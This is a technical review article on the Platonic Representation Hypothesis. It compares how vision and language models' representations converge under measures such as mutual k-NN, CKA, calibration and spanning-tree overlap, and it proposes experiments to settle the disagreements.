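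They also worked out what the models might converge to in an idealized world. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one photograph and one caption. A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell observations that occurred close together from random pairs. It does best if the inner product of two observations *a* and *b* equals

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}$$

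where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together. Two photographs occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two captions. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same table of inner products, apart from the constant. All their distances would be equal and their CKA would be 1.

The evidence concerns a weaker property than equal distances. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ran the images through vision models and the captions through three families of language models. They capped unusually large activations, scaled each activation vector to length 1, computed mutual k-NN with *k* = 10 for every pair of layers, and kept the highest score. Scores rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted web text. Better vision models also matched language models more closely.

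The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

They had tried CKA first and found only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They then chose nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but a trend is weaker evidence when researchers choose the score after another one has failed to show it clearly. To their credit, they reported the weak CKA result. They also varied the number of neighbours in CKNNA, the version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as the number fell.

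### What calibration removes

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 items with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They used permutation to calibrate the score of the best layer pair and measured how closely each score followed the language models' ranking by performance.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
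| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA and the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw can both be true. A correlation measures how steadily a score rises, regardless of how far, so a small, steady increase would produce both results.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close items and uses their exact distances, and it showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They see it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, because equal distances imply the same neighbours. They found a similar pattern with video, where the neighbour trend appeared only for the two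 largest video models.

This result is about whether similarity rises with capability, so it doesn't imply that vision and language models have no global similarity. A later study found calibrated CKA scores between 0.66 and 0.82 on the same images with longer, machine-written captions. The correlation of 0.45 doesn't rule out a trend either. Its 95% interval would run from −0.17 to 0.81 if the twelve models were independent, but they come from only three families.

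Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the CKA trend. As in any permutation test on a maximum, the layer pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold. Suppose the best layer pair scores 0.40 for a small language model and 0.48 for a large one, and both pairs have a chance level of 0.10. If the highest chance level across all layer pairs is 0.20 for the small model and 0.35 for the large one, the calibrated scores are about 0.25 and 0.20, so the trend reverses. Correcting each best pair for its own chance level would preserve the trend, with scores of about 0.33 and 0.42.

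Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Language models | Trend in the highest raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained after calibration only in Pythia, the one family in which raw CKA grew faster than the highest chance level. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence is limited because OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 have only three sizes each, and even a perfect ordering of three sizes gives a p-value of 1/6.

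When they repeated the BLOOMZ comparison at the middle layer without capping large activations, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in mutual k-NN from 0.84 to −0.92. At that layer, even the neighbour trend depends on a preprocessing step that most readers would skip over. The very large activations common in language models are a likely cause.

### Larger collections of images

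A collection of 1,024 items is sparse. If it contains only one photograph of a red sports car, that photograph's nearest neighbour may be a lorry because nothing closer is available, and the two captions may be nearest neighbours for the same reason. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be another car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption that names the same make of car. The two models would then give different neighbours, even though both are sensible.

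In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of collection size. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million captioned web images. The models were DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| *k* = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| *k* = 1% of the collection | 0.135 | roughly unchanged |

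The same pattern appeared with other vision and language models, and after reselecting the best layers at each collection size. The link with capability also depended on *k*. With a million items, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better at *k* = 10, but they did when *k* was 1% of the collection.

Scores for pairs of models of the same kind fell much less. As the collection grew to a million items, mutual k-NN at *k* = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. The score therefore doesn't have to collapse in a large collection. Shi and colleagues found the same difference between same-kind and vision-language pairs on up to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the collection, which would halve the score for unrelated models, lowered it by about 33% for vision-language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models and 1%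 for language models that differed only in their seed.

The comparison with same-kind pairs is a little unfair, because two vision models receive the same photograph, whereas a caption leaves most of the photograph out. A language model can't encode the angle of a car if the caption doesn't mention it. Koepke and colleagues therefore used a model to write captions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. The longer captions raised the scores, but scores still fell as the collection grew, so short captions explain only part of the decline.

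Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so they conclude that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is coarse. On this view, vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently.

To look at the details, they used ImageNet photographs, whose class labels allow separate comparisons within and between classes. When they kept only the three largest principal components of each model, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. The smaller components improved each model's match with its own full representation, so they were not just noise. This is good evidence that the two models share their largest directions and differ in the smaller ones.

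The comparisons within classes fit the coarse reading less well. Koepke and colleagues expressed vision-language RSA as a share of the score between two vision models. The share was 51–58% over all images and 77–85% within single classes, where only fine distinctions remain. When whole classes were compared by their averages, vision-language RSA was 0.79 and the weakest vision pair scored 0.94, a share of 84%. Relative to two vision models, then, vision and language models agreed about as well within classes as between classes. If they shared only broad categories, their agreement within classes should have been much worse.

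### Why correcting for chance does not settle it

The chance level of mutual k-NN falls as the collection grows, so one might hope that correcting for it would show whether agreement really declines. With *k* = 10, chance is about 0.0098 for 1,024 items and 0.0000007 for 15 million. Subtracting it turns 0.135 into 0.125 and leaves 0.008 as it was, so the decline remains. Dividing by it gives the opposite impression. The score is 14 times chance in the small collection and 12,000 times chance in the large one. (Koepke and colleagues give the second ratio as about 800, which doesn't match their own numbers.)

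Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The difference from chance measures how close two models are to having the same neighbours, on a scale where identical models score 1 whatever the size of the collection, so 0.008 is very far from identical. The ratio measures how much one model's neighbours help predict the other's. Koepke and colleagues dismiss the ratio because the hypothesis is that the models share a representation, and a high ratio with 1% overlap is only partial agreement.

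The ratio does contain some information about how coarse the agreement is, however. Suppose two models sort items into the same *C* categories and otherwise choose neighbours at random within each category. In a category with *m* items, they share about *k*/*m* of their neighbours. Averaging over all items gives

$$\mathrm{mKNN}\approx C\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

as long as every category has more than *k* items. The score is *C* times chance, whatever the sizes of the categories. Agreement on 100 categories would give 0.00007 in the large collection, less than a hundredth of the observed 0.008. To reach 12,000 times chance, the models would have to agree on at least 12,000 categories, which is far finer than "animal" or "vehicle" and finer than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

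This is the strongest reply to the coarse reading, and it has some independent support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also concludes that vision and language models share subtle distinctions and that those distinctions match human judgments.

Near-duplicates could undermine the reply. With 1,024 queries and ten neighbours each, a score of 0.008 means about 82 shared neighbours in total. At *k* = 1, the total is only about one. Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches they examined in the large collections were near-copies their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. If one query in twelve has a single near-copy that both models find, those copies alone account for the whole score. An easy way to test whether the fine-grained agreement is real would be to remove copies more strictly and count how many of the 82 remain.

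### Global links or nearest neighbours again

You et al. objected to the Aristotelian reading for a different reason. Mutual k-NN is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. If one keeps its trend and the other loses it, either difference could be the cause. They therefore wanted a score that is global but ignores distances.

Their solution uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* items with the smallest total length. They build one tree for each model and compute the share of links the two trees have in common. For unrelated models, this share averages 2/*n*, or about 0.002 with 1,024 items. The overlap was significant after calibration for all 204 vision-language pairs, and it generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that agreement on which items are related extends to the global scale.

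The toy models from the beginning give some reason for caution. In both, the tree links the cat to the dog and the car to the truck, and a third link joins the animals to the vehicles. In model A the third link is cat–car or dog–truck, which are equally long, and in model B it is cat–truck or dog–car. The trees share two of their three links, but both shared links connect nearest neighbours, and the trees differ in the only link that reflects how the two groups are arranged.

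Shi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If no two distances are equal, the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the real models, they made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the shared links, which probably explains why tree overlap and mutual k-NN ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (correlation 0.968). The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, also matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs. But this agreement showed no clear increase with size in the BLOOMZ models (*p* = 0.23). So there is good evidence of some global agreement, but not yet that it grows with capability.

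You and colleagues also tested whether shared links have similar lengths. They divided all distances in a model by a typical large distance and gave each shared link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X-\log d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models. This τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. A link that is 10% longer in one model gets a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

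| Tolerance τ | Share of the mutual k-NN score that remains | Share of the tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so requiring equal distances lowers measured similarity about as much locally as globally. The increase with model size also flattened as the tolerance became stricter. These results are good evidence that the difference between CKA and mutual k-NN has more to do with distances than with scale.

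It is less clear how much the distances disagree. The mutual k-NN column is roughly what one would get if the lengths of shared links differed by about 16% on average. Distances between high-dimensional vectors often vary little, so 16% could be as much as two randomly chosen links differ. The permutation test can't resolve this, because shuffling the items removes the shared links along with any agreement in their lengths. At the strictest tolerance, 89.7% of pairs still had significant local scores, but that may mean only that they share neighbours. A better null would keep the shared links and shuffle their lengths.

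Two models' distances might differ only because the models stretch them differently while ranking them identically. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in an idealized setting when two contrastive learners have different training objectives. Neighbours would then match perfectly while CKA stayed below 1. They found almost no sign of this in the real vision and language models. After rescaling and shifting the distances, allowing any order-preserving stretch explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. The models differ in which items are closer, as well as in how much closer.

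### Reference scores for 0.16

Herbst and colleagues partly answered Huh and colleagues' question about how to read 0.16 by measuring mutual k-NN for several kinds of model pair. On the Wikipedia captions, a recent vision model and a recent language model scored 0.143, compared with about 0.5 for two vision models or two language models. On two collections with cleaner captions, the best vision-language pairs exceeded 0.3.

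Surprisingly, those pairs scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on images together with their captions. This training brings an image close to its own caption but doesn't require the two to have the same neighbours. A newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored highest. So a score of 0.3 is respectable for comparing images with text, though well below what two models of the same kind achieve.

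The agreement also occupies a small part of each representation. The language models' representations have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but when Herbst and colleagues reduced the models to their principal components, about 100 dimensions preserved most of the score. Very strong compression destroyed the agreement. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that the larger components carry the agreement, although 100 dimensions is many more than three.

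The trend with capability is less clear in newer models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the models Huh and colleagues had used and checked whether it predicted the scores of stronger language models. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, it still had some predictive value. Where the line failed, the old rate of increase didn't continue, but the newer models' scores could still be rising more slowly. The increase that Herbst and colleagues found with detailed captions also held for science questions, with a correlation of 0.73. They found no significant correlation for arithmetic word problems, probably because knowing what things look like helps a model less with arithmetic than with describing the world.

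### Moving directions from one model to another

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares the directions in which one must push a model's activations to make a given word more likely, rather than the activations themselves. Each word has one such direction in each model. If two models have the same geometry, a single rotation should map one model's directions onto the other's, including the directions for words not used to fit the rotation.

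The first comparison used 23 language models from five families and 1,456 words. Debiased CKA between the models' tables of word directions averaged 0.78 in late layers and 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Part of this agreement was already present in the fixed vectors the models use to score output words, which had a CKA of 0.64. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. Directions carried into another language model by a rotation steered it 92% as well as directions carried over by the best unrestricted linear map. Since a rotation preserves distances, these language models seem to share much of their geometry.

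Murphy and Brostow applied the same method to language and vision. They used fewer than 600 class names to fit a rotation from a language model to image classifiers that had never seen text. They then tested it on 120 other classes, having removed closely related names from the fitting set. A word's rotated direction raised the score of the matching class above almost all others, and the reverse mapping also worked.

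This is stronger evidence than a similarity score in one respect, because it shows that the shared structure affects what the models do. It also suggests that vision and language models share more than lists of neighbours. But the items are whole classes, such as breeds of dog, and Koepke and colleagues already accept that models agree well between classes. The experiment doesn't test whether two photographs of the same breed have matching positions in both models.

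### What would divide the two sides

The disagreement is narrower than the names of the hypotheses suggest. Nobody disputes that vision and language models agree far more than chance, or that they agree less than two models of the same kind. Shi and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues also agree that a larger collection makes a fixed *k* a finer test. Huh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that alignment can't exceed the information that images and captions share.

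Researchers still disagree about whether the gap will close as models improve. Huh and colleagues expect it to shrink until missing information is the only limit. Koepke and colleagues think the gap is mainly organizational, because longer captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words while agreement between vision models and between language models stayed high.

A fairer upper reference would help separate these views. One could collect images that each have two captions by different writers, give the first caption to one language model and the second to another, and compute mutual k-NN as the collection grows. Both models read text, but the two captions omit different details, much as captions omit details of the image in the vision-language comparison. If this score falls as fast as the vision-language score, missing information is enough to explain the decline. If it stays much higher,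 vision and language models probably organize the details differently. The reference would be slightly too high, since people tend to mention the same things about a picture.

The next step would be to repeat the comparison with increasingly capable models, using detailed captions, no near-duplicates, and layers and preprocessing fixed in advance. The competing accounts predict different results:

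| Account | What should rise with capability |
|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | neighbour agreement at every scale and debiased CKA, up to the two-caption reference |
| Gröger and colleagues | neighbour agreement, but not debiased CKA |
| Koepke and colleagues | agreement among the nearest 1%, but not among the nearest few in a large collection |
| You and colleagues | shared neighbours and shared links between groups, but not agreement on their lengths |

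Even the first result would leave one part of the Platonic hypothesis untested. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlated activations don't show what the activations represent. Two models could converge because people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and the shared structure would then reflect human habits as much as the world. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry, that researchers may be steering models towards human-like representations. Testing whether convergence depends on people's choice of data would require models trained on data that people did not select, such as continuous recordings from automatic sensors.
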